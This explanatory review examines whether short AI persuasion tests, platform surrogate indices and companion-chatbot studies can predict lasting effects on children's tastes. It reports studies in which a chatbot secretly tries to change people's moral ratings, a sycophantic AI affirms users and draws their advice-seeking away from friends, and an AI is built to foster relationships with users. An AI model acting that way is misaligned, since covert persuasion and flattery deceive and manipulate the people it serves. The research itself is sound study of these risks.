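Talking to AI moved agreement by about 13 or 14 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

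Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of AI's advantage to the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It is hard to guess from this how a child would respond. A nine-year-old may not read 294 words, but AI's lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and children know less than adults about most issues.

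A change in someone's rating doesn't guarantee a change in their behaviour. In a separate experiment by the same team, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how well different persuasion strategies changed attitudes and how well they changed behaviour. In one of its studies, a strategy that relied on information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at changing behaviour. If the same is true of teenagers, a test that only measures how much they like coding could misidentify which chatbot is most likely to get them to join the club.

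### How small pushes add up

A short test measures one push. Its effect on a child's preferences over the years also depends on how many pushes follow and how much of each one lasts. A simple model combines these:

shift this week = carry-over × shift last week + push

Suppose a feed pushes a girl's interest in gaming up by 0.02 standard deviations a week, and 98% of any existing shift carries over to the next week. The shift is 0.02 after one week and 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02, or about 0.04, after two. After a year, it is

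0.02 × (1 − 0.98⁵²) ÷ (1 − 0.98) ≈ 0.65

If a feed raised children's interest by 0.65 standard deviations, a child who would otherwise have had average interest would be at about the 74th percentile. Researchers could detect a difference that large with fewer than 40 children in each group. But an ordinary persuasion test would almost certainly miss the effect of a single week, which is only 0.02 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 39,200 children in each group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02²). They would still need about 4,600 in each group if they also had a first rating from each child that predicted the second as well as in *The AI's Poker Face*.

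The same push can also come to almost nothing. The table keeps it at 0.02 and changes only the carry-over.

| Carried over each week | Time for half of a push to fade | Shift after one year | Shift after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Never | 1.04 | 5.20 |
| 98% | 34 weeks | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 95% | 14 weeks | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 7 weeks | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1 week | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A shift of 5.2 standard deviations is hardly possible, so if each push carried over fully, the pushes would have to weaken at some point. The other rows are all plausible, and researchers have no good estimate of carry-over for children's tastes.

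A follow-up after two weeks does little to reveal the weekly carry-over, the share of an effect that remains from one week to the next. Suppose a conversation shifts an attitude by 0.4 standard deviations. Two weeks later, 0.38 remains if the weekly carry-over is 98%, and 0.32 if it is 90%. Telling these apart would take about 4,400 people in each group, even if researchers knew the immediate effect exactly. After six months, 0.24 or 0.03 would remain, and about 350 people in each group would be enough. Persuasion researchers could learn more about how effects accumulate by contacting the same participants six months later than by recruiting thousands of new ones.

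The model also assumes that every push has the same size and direction. If the weekly push were equally likely to be up or down, the typical shift after a year would be only about 0.09 with 98% carry-over. Random pushes like these may better describe a chatbot that a child asks about something different every week. If the push always had the same direction but lost 5% of its strength each week, perhaps because the girl got bored, the shift after a year would be 0.19. A feed that learns what holds her attention could push harder over time.

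### Does one conversation have a lasting effect?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that lasted for two weeks in a small laboratory study. The participants were 53 adults in Hong Kong, aged 23 on average. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated how immoral eight events were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. After rating each event, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the event and secretly tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether dogs or cats are better. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the events again.

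| What the chatbot tried to do | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the rating stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make it more lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neither (neutral chat) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes seem to last and even grow. However, the chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people answer again, because some were extreme by chance. This effect, called regression to the mean, moves these ratings in the same direction the chatbot argued for. Suppose the average rating is 6 and a fifth of the variation in ratings is momentary error. People who first answered 7.5 would then average 7.2 later, even if nobody had tried to persuade them.

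Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings, which came from neutral chats, into high and low ones. Neither group moved much during the five minutes, so the immediate effect of the persuasion looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The gap between them therefore narrowed, although the researchers read this result as evidence that the persuasion lasted. The study would be more convincing if it compared the total change in the persuaded ratings, from first to last, with the change in control ratings that started out equally extreme.

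A change in moral ratings also didn't carry over reliably to a closely related judgement. Two weeks later, the persuasive conversations had no clear overall effect on how severely participants thought each wrongdoer should be punished.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, found effects that faded much sooner. In their study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city or stay where his partner wanted to live, and answered a questionnaire about their values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

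People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal goals, such as success, relative to social ones. They moved 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations further in that direction than the readers did. By the third dilemma, later in a session that typically took 29 minutes, the differences were close to zero.

The studies measured different things, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. Teng's participants went back to the same events they had discussed and may have remembered their conclusions. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after a new dilemma, and those priorities seem to have returned to what they were before. A lasting preference is more like a general priority than a judgment about one case, so Rahman and colleagues' study is probably the better guide to how a single conversation affects it.

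Rapid fading doesn't rule out accumulation. If 95% of a shift of 0.4 standard deviations disappears within minutes and the rest fades slowly, a shift of 0.02 remains. A study with 50 people in each group could not have detected that. With weekly conversations, the total shift after a year would be 0.65 standard deviations if 98% of the remaining shift carried over from each week to the next, and 0.04 if half did.

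A two-month gap is more useful, but many participants don't come back. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 American adults talk about sustainability with one of four animated characters or a text chatbot, or have no conversation. Immediately afterwards, all four characters had led people to pick more sustainable products in a mock shop. About two months later, 287 people returned, and only those who had talked to the beluga whale character still chose clearly more sustainable products than the control group. The whale did not clearly outperform the other characters, so its result may be partly due to chance. The researchers had also scheduled another conversation in between, so the result doesn't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

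Repeated conversations would provide more direct evidence. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults. Each person discussed one topic with one model once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation. The paper describes how the researchers collected and checked the data but reports no results on persuasion.

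Others can use the data to see whether people report more or less change as the weeks go by. They can also compare the four models, because the researchers assigned them at random. Every participant talked to a model, so there is no comparison group that didn't. Participants estimated how much each conversation had changed their opinion, rather than rating the same attitude before and after it, and people may be poor judges of that change. In Teng's study, participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally convincing.

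Carrillo and colleagues' final group was 29% of the 2,644 users who registered. People who enjoy arguing with a chatbot probably stayed longer. Four weeks is also a short time to study how effects accumulate. In the model, a weekly push of 0.02 would add up to only about 0.08 by then, whether 98% or 95% carried over from week to week.

### Influence that nobody intended

Most persuasion tests tell the model which side to argue, but most feeds and companions aren't instructed to change what a child wants. Rahman and colleagues still found a shift when they told models not to advocate values or recommend a decision. In *The AI's Poker Face*, conversations changed opinions even without explicit instructions to persuade, and the direction and size of the change differed between conditions.

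A persuasion test also ends with the conversation, so it misses what a child looks for afterward. At home, a girl who becomes slightly more interested in whales after a chat may ask about them again the next day and search for videos, and her feed will then offer more of them. In the model, if the content she looks for each week adds 1% of her existing shift, the effective carry-over rises from 98% to 99%. The shift after a year then increases from 0.65 to 0.81 standard deviations, and its eventual ceiling doubles from 1 to 2. To measure this, researchers would have to record what participants look for after they leave, for instance by giving them a searchable feed to use for a month.

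Researchers also have to decide in advance which attitude to measure. A chatbot that argues for a coding club may fail to interest a girl in coding but teach her to consult a chatbot about decisions before she consults her friends. A test with one question about coding would record no effect. Rahman and colleagues found one change only because they looked at more than averages and measured twice. By the third dilemma, people who had talked to a model differed less from one another in how strongly they ranked some values above others, although they still ranked different values highest. This change had not been clear right after the conversation.

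Asking about many outcomes also raises the risk of false positives. With 40 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about two apparent effects. Researchers can guard against this by searching for unexpected changes in half of their participants and then checking whether the same changes appear in the other half.

### Experiments with children

All the tests described so far used adults. The closest experiments with children study conformity, which means going along with what others say or do, and most use robots or toys with scripted lines.

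In *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018), each child, aged seven to nine, sat at a table with three small humanoid robots. The robots, and then the child, said which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all the robots gave the same wrong answer. The 22 children with robots made more mistakes in those rounds than 21 children who did the task alone, and 74% of the mistakes matched the robots' answer. If the children had been guessing between the two wrong lines, about half would have matched. The robots made no clear difference in the six rounds when they were right. Adults went along with a group of people but not with the robots.

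The result for adults may not hold generally. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* reports that adults have conformed to robots in some experiments but not in others.

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested 40 children aged 4 to 10. The children said whether acts such as hitting another child were "OK or not OK". Some then played a game with a talking doll, which a researcher controlled by phone, and answered again after hearing the doll call every act OK. The 12 children with the doll changed more answers to "OK" than the 14 who had no partner (p = 0.048). The difference was clear for moral questions but not for social conventions, such as standing up during story time. The pattern was reversed for children with an adult partner.

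The doll failed to get children to disobey. A researcher gave each child a box, asked them not to open it and left the room for five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look inside. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, and those with the adult waited 3 minutes 51 seconds. Some scolded the doll for being naughty. Williams and colleagues suggest that children may have treated the doll as a younger child who didn't know the rules, or agreed that hitting was OK just to see what the doll would do. With 12 children and several comparisons, the effect on moral answers could also be due to chance.

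In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary-school students worked on a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong answer. All the students produced evidence for the correct solution during the task, but three accepted the robot's answer at once and another 11 accepted it after a debate. The other eight did not accept it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many students would have abandoned the right answer without the robot.

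Younger children may trust a machine even when its explanations are poor. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, four- to six-year-olds preferred a voice assistant's explanations of science to another child's, whether or not the explanations were circular. They may have reasonably guessed that the assistant usually knows more.

Children can go along with an answer without believing it. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes earlier research in which children as young as four conformed more when they spoke in front of others than when they pointed in private. In another experiment, children repeated adults' wrong answer about which line was longest, but relied on their own judgment when they needed the longest piece to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The children in Vollmer's study answered aloud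 in front of the robots, so they may have known the right answer all along. Vollmer and colleagues could have checked by asking them again in private.

Other people's influence on six-year-olds can last at least a day, according to the title of the conformity study. Neither Vollmer's team nor Williams's retested the children on a later day.

Children's own accounts can't supply what these tests miss. In *Who will you imitate?*, children played a game with a robot that made some odd movements. They later said they had copied it more than the video recordings showed, perhaps because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. A persuasion test that asks a child for a rating straight after a friendly chat could have the same problem. The youngest children can only manage two or three options, so researchers would also have to replace the 0-to-100 scale with a cruder one, which would make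 small shifts even harder to detect.

### In defence of short tests

Short tests identify causes because researchers randomly assign participants to chatbots. Dropout is also a smaller problem when the test takes only one session.

The tests are cheap enough to repeat whenever a company releases a new model. Rahman and colleagues paid 200 people about $12 an hour for half an hour each, or a little over $1,000 in total.

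Researchers can use the same procedure to compare models or change one feature at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues learned why AI was so persuasive by limiting the length and speed of its replies. Developers could try similar limits as a safeguard. But comparisons need large samples. Rahman and colleagues found no difference between the three models, but their study could reliably detect only a gap nearly as large as the shift itself.

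A positive result also sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that moves adults' views by 13 points in 14 minutes can do at least that much to similar adults when someone instructs it to. For some risks, such as a companion that promotes a sponsor's products, this evidence may justify precautions without waiting years for more data. The result doesn't set a lower bound on lasting change in a child's preferences, because the effect could fade completely. A result of zero doesn't set an upper bound, since the test could easily have missed a push of 0.02.

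Developers could make the tests more informative without giving up these advantages. They could randomly assign participants to one, four or twelve conversations and measure everyone six months after their last conversation. Multi-week trials of AI companions have already tested some of this with adults. If twelve conversations had no more lasting effect than one, large accumulated effects would be less likely, at least for that model and those topics. If the lasting effect were several times larger, researchers would have a much stronger reason to run a longer trial with teenagers.

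## When a short experiment can predict a long-run effect

Online platforms use short experiments to predict effects that they can't wait to measure. According to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), platforms with over 10 million monthly users each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. The companies care more about whether people will still be using the service in six months. If their prediction methods also worked for tastes and aspirations, researchers could estimate within weeks how a feed will affect a child years later.

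### How platforms extrapolate

The simplest prediction uses an early measurement of the outcome itself. Suppose a new ranking raises viewing time by 3% in its first week, and effects in past tests typically shrank by a third over six months. Analysts would then predict a long-run rise of 2%. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, who broadly agreed that more elaborate methods often predict no better than this one.

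When the outcome has no early version, analysts can combine several short-run measures, called surrogates. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method that needs two datasets. One is the experiment, which shows how the change affected the surrogates. The other follows different people for longer and shows how the surrogates relate to the long-run outcome. From the second dataset, analysts calculate

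surrogate index = E[Y | S, X]

The surrogate index is the average long-run outcome (Y) among people with the same surrogates (S) and the same starting characteristics (X), such as age. Analysts use it to predict Y for everyone in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They built an index from data on three places and used it to predict the programme's effect in a fourth, Riverside. Its estimates from a year and a half of data were close to the programme's effects over nine years. The surrogates included employment and earnings, so the index mostly predicted later employment from earlier employment. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar match between an index's estimate and the effect on revenue over 18 months.

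### An effect that bypasses the surrogate

Even with random assignment, the index depends on three more assumptions. The whole long-run effect must pass through the surrogates (full mediation). No unmeasured factor can influence both the surrogates and the long-run outcome. The link between the surrogates and that outcome must also be the same in the new experiment as in the older data.

Suppose a company wants to predict how a new feed for 10-year-olds will affect their interest in drawing at 16. After a month, children with the new feed rate their interest 4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than children with the old one. In an earlier panel study, each extra point at 10 was associated with an extra half point at 16. The predicted effect at 16 is an increase of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points.

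But the new feed also takes up the hour that many of the children used to spend drawing. On average, they practise one hour less a week, never become good at drawing and lose 5 points of interest by age 16. None of this affects their ratings after a month. The true effect is 2 − 5 = −3 points, so the company would launch the feed believing that it encourages children to draw, when it actually puts them off. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox.

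Adding practice as a second surrogate would fix the prediction. If the panel showed that each weekly hour was worth 5 points at 16, and the first weight stayed the same, the index would give

0.5 × 4 + 5 × (−1) = −3

Analysts would have to think of practice before the test, though, and a platform doesn't normally record what children do away from the screen.

Unmeasured factors can distort the weights. A child with artistic parents may rate drawing highly at 10 and still draw at 16 because her parents encourage her throughout. If such parents account for 0.3 of the panel's weight of 0.5, a feed that raises the early rating by 4 points adds only 0.8 points at 16 through that rating. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such confounding leads to overestimates.

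The third assumption fails when a new product moves the surrogate in a new way. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on adverts. Clicks predict purchases if the adverts are informative, but clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in buying. An expert at the workshop described how to game such a measure. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can send a notification every seven days, which raises day 7 activity without necessarily affecting day 60 activity.

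Analysts can't detect any of these failures from the two datasets alone, because neither records both which version people got and what happened to them years later. To find out whether an index works, somebody has to run a long experiment.

### How often short tests mislead

Sometimes a change helps at first and harms later, or the other way round. Most of the workshop's experts did not consider such reversals a common problem. They thought published work exaggerates how often reversals happen because these cases are more interesting. Much of the public evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days for 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The predictions and the results led to the same statistical conclusion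 about 95% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because roughly four-fifths or more of the results were not statistically significant by either method. A rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would also have agreed most of the time. The 63-day outcome was also an average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days made up 22% of the outcome they were used to predict. The two-week predictions identified only 65% of the versions that the two-month results favoured. But of the versions that looked good enough to launch after two weeks, 79% still did after two months, and none turned out to be significantly worse.

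The exceptions are mostly changes to the quality of what people see. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two in the table, and Sigerson and colleagues describe the third.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group | Posts viewed up by about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
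| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

In Facebook's test, most of the impact came from switching off the measures against clickbait and pages full of adverts. People may click on such posts for months before they tire of them. Microsoft found a similar pattern when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their queries, which could be mistaken for greater engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

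A short test can also get the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Pandora, an American internet radio service, randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising for 21 months. At first, 1% more adverts reduced listening by about 0.02%, but by the end the reduction was 0.07%. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a one-month test would have underestimated it by a factor of about three. Statistical methods that did not use the random assignment sometimes got even the direction wrong.

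In a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* found that the effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. Analysts therefore can't use the same factor to convert short-run effects into long-run effects for every outcome, even on the same platform.

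The experts' confidence that reversals are rare is based partly on unpublished experience, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also usually end ordinary tests early if the effects are very large, especially if they are bad, and reserve long tests for the most important changes. The tests that run for years may therefore provide little evidence about the rest.

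### What lasts when the test ends

For children's tastes, it matters whether an effect outlasts the feed that caused it. Two large experiments followed users afterwards, with different results.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying Spotify users who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed each of them ten podcasts. A model chose one group's podcasts using their music history, while the other group got the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country. Personalisation increased podcast plays by 28.9%. Among people who played any, the categories they played were 11.5% less varied, as measured by entropy. Personalisation also led to about 10% more plays from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, which could mean that people had started to look for podcasts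 themselves.

Holtz and colleagues tracked the same users for another two and a half months. The differences soon shrank, and some disappeared. They conclude that brief exposure to personalised podcasts did not change long-term listening. But Spotify briefly removed the list after the test and then gave everyone the personalised version in a less prominent position, so the later comparison is between people who got personalised podcasts early and people who got them a few weeks later. Exposure was also slight. The average user played about 0.1 podcasts during the test, and the app hid the list once someone had played or followed one. The result is good evidence that two weeks of personalised suggestions needn't change people's tastes lastingly, but it doesn't show the effect of using them for years.

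In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found a longer-lasting effect. In 2022, a Chinese short-video platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week, it gave these clips a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users, ending the boost for each user once one of the clips had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign backfired, with use between 1 and 5 a.m. 14.75% higher in the group with the boost and total use 2.18% higher. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six more weeks, and night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

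Luo and colleagues think that when people watched a celebrity clip, the recommender detected an interest that had been underrepresented in their feeds, and then recommended more of what celebrity fans tend to watch. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming's share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group (about 4.1% of the feed instead of 3.9%), and the share for books was 2.4% lower. Live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking does not control, showed no effect.

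The explanation is plausible, but the effect is surprisingly large. Only 18% of the boosted group saw a reminder clip, compared with 2% of the others. If the clips account for the whole difference in night-time use between the groups, the people who saw one because of the boost used the app at night about 93% more. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more, and they did not measure whether anyone was better or worse off.

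The two experiments' results may differ because Spotify's lists stayed fixed, while the video feed kept adapting to what people watched. If so, part of the lasting change on the video platform was in the software's record of its users. To separate this from a change in the users' tastes, researchers could give some of them new accounts with no history. If the extra viewing disappeared, the recommender had been sustaining it. If it continued, or if the users' choices from a controlled set of clips also differed, their tastes had probably changed.

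### Why this transfers poorly to children

Platforms mostly use early viewing to predict later viewing, or early revenue to predict later revenue. These predictions can miss changes in what a child wants. A girl's viewing time can stay the same while her ambition changes from vet to streamer. Sigerson and colleagues note that early measurements work badly for rare, one-off decisions such as booking a trip, and choosing a career is rarer still. Trying something is also a poor guide to liking it. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, found that the podcasts Spotify's users were most likely to try were often not the ones they kept listening to.

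Attitudes are also much harder to change than clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically shift broad outcomes such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. They caution that such results don't mean platforms have no influence on these outcomes. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group. A surrogate index would have to be learned from effects this small, and most experiments with children could not detect them.

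The long run in platform studies is short compared with childhood. Two weeks are 22% of the 63 days in the Netflix study but only about 0.5% of the seven years between a child's ninth and sixteenth birthdays. In the accumulation model, a two-week test would capture 4% of the eventual shift if 98% of the shift carried over each week, and 10% if 95% did. Researchers would have to multiply the test result by about 25 in the first case and 10 in the second, and they don't know which carryover rate is closer to the true one for children. The right multiplier may also change with age, since an interest at 9 probably predicts less about the future than one at 14.

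Finally, nobody has a collection of long experiments that measured children's tastes. Netflix used 123 past tests to check a new proxy for its long-term goal, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). Experiments that measure taste are rare and short. For *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), researchers randomly assigned people to hear more or less varied electronic music for four weeks and asked their opinion of the genre every week. A hundred such studies would show how tastes change over a month, but not which changes last until adulthood.

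### What a platform would need to record

To build a surrogate index for children's preferences, a platform would first have to keep children in randomly assigned versions of its feed for years. It would need to record each child's version, the full slates shown and the child's choices, and the date of every major software change. It would also need measures that don't depend on the feed, such as children's choices from a controlled set of clips, their beliefs about particular jobs and the occupations they hope to have. The drawing example shows why the platform should also ask about practice, friends and school subjects. Researchers would repeat these measures after a month, a year and five years.

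One experiment could test an index, but learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates. Twenty experiments, each able to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, would need about 63,000 children in total who stayed to the end. The experiments would also have to test changes similar to those whose effects the platform wants to predict, because an index learned from changes to notifications may be useless for changes to ranking.

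Chance can make a surrogate look better than it is. If one group happens to contain more gaming fans, its early and late interest in gaming will both be higher, even if the feed did nothing. Across many experiments, early differences will then seem to predict late ones. Analysts can avoid this by randomly splitting each experiment's participants into two halves, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. They should then test the index on experiments they did not use to build it.

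### The case for a holdout group

A long-running holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who keep an older or simpler version of a system while everyone else gets the new one. Researchers can later compare the two groups' tastes directly, so they don't need to assume that the whole effect passes through a surrogate.

Platforms already run holdouts for their own purposes. Twitter began one in 2016 whose members saw a chronological feed. They were still seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users in a 2022 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Spotify had "long-term hold out" groups at the time of its podcast test. With permission from the children and their parents, a company could ask such a group about their hobbies and the jobs they hope to have. If a platform held out 20,000 13-year-olds and 5,000 of them answered at 16, researchers could compare them with 5,000 others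 outside the holdout and detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. For an AI companion, the holdout could use a version without memory.

The main objection to a long holdout is that its results come late. The children in the study will be 16 by then, and the feed will have changed many times. A holdout also measures the combined effect of all those changes, and Sigerson and colleagues list separating their effects as an unsolved problem. An index could predict the effect of next month's update. But parents may care more about the combined effect, since that is what their children experience, and companies could start a new holdout every year to keep the results current. Nobody can check whether an index works without some long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment. For children's preferences, it therefore makes sense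 to start with holdouts and use the results to find out which early measures to trust.

A holdout group of children would need rules that companies' own tests often lack. Children in the group should still get safety fixes. Their simpler feed should not learn from users outside the group, because those users' behaviour could expose the children to the new feed's influence. Researchers would also have to keep surveying children who delete the app, because a feed may drive away those with particular tastes.

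## What longer studies of AI companions have found

Researchers have followed users of AI companions for about a year, far longer than any persuasion test. But they have mostly followed adults, and have asked about loneliness, well-being and dependence. The closest they have come to measuring preferences is asking people what they want from the AI, or whether they would rather take a problem to it than to a friend.

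### Adults followed for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 (46%) answered all four, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). Their average age was 40. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, for example for companionship or advice on life decisions.

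In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people whose social use had increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. This pattern, which looks like a reinforcing spiral, came from a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't clearly predict feeling less connected.

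In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the disagreement by saying that social connection is a more stable trait, closer to a person's self-image, so she would expect a chatbot to affect it less than it affects recent feelings. A woman who has talked mostly to a chatbot for months may say she has felt isolated and still believe that she has good friends. If Dunn is right, a study lasting several years might find that connection eventually falls too. But the difference could also be due to chance, since similar underlying effects can produce one statistically significant result and one that narrowly misses significance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

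They also asked about events such as breakups and house moves, which might affect both loneliness and chatbot use. Breakups predicted feeling less connected but not using chatbots more. Other changes in people's lives could still explain the results.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The study lost 63% of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group had left the recruitment website and could not be contacted. Roughly nine in ten of the rest completed the second survey. However, those who returned had used Character.AI less intensively and had lower well-being at the start than those who did not. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

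People who had used the chatbots one standard deviation more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship (by 0.32 standard deviations) and confided in them more (by 0.28), even after the analysis accounted for how much they already did both. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described their relationship with them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some people may have come to want something from the chatbot that they had not wanted at first, but two waves of data were not enough to separate such a change from stable differences between people.

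The evidence on well-being is weaker than suggested by the study's subtitle, which links companionship to lower well-being "through lower human interaction". Heavier use at the start had no clear direct link with well-being a year later. There was a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots more at the second survey had lower well-being. People who used chatbots more at that point also spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots.

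### Trials lasting three to five weeks

Random assignment can separate these explanations if the trial compares the right groups. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They exchanged over 300,000 messages with the chatbot, about 11 per person a day. Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

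People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in. They may have used it more because they were already lonely, and OpenAI cautions that such correlations are not causal. The trial also can't show how people would have fared without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a group without a companion in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

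Trials that varied the AI's manner found clearer effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a four-week trial in which some people talked to an AI designed to build a relationship with them and others talked to one designed to avoid doing so. The first group's stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). The effect was largest when the AI sought a relationship only moderately. The behavioural evidence was less clear, since the two groups did not differ significantly, on average, in how often they said goodbye to the AI.

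Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied AI that readily affirms what users think. After three weeks with it, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their social lives. When people could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one, which made them feel most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better. If a child changes whom she asks for advice, that could matter more than any single piece of advice, because it affects whose views she hears on everything else.

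An AI companion's memory may affect users less than repeated use does, at least at first. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships every day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third had neither. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and how useful they found it, came mainly from repeated use rather than from personalisation. If this also holds for children over longer periods, researchers who compare a companion with a version that has no memory will miss most of its influence, because both groups will be using an AI repeatedly. However, the study lasted only five days, so the version with memory had few earlier conversations to draw on.

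Studies would reveal more if they compared chatbots with people. In another of Dunn's experiments, described by the Association for Psychological Science, university students interacted with a supportive chatbot, interacted with a randomly chosen student, or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did.

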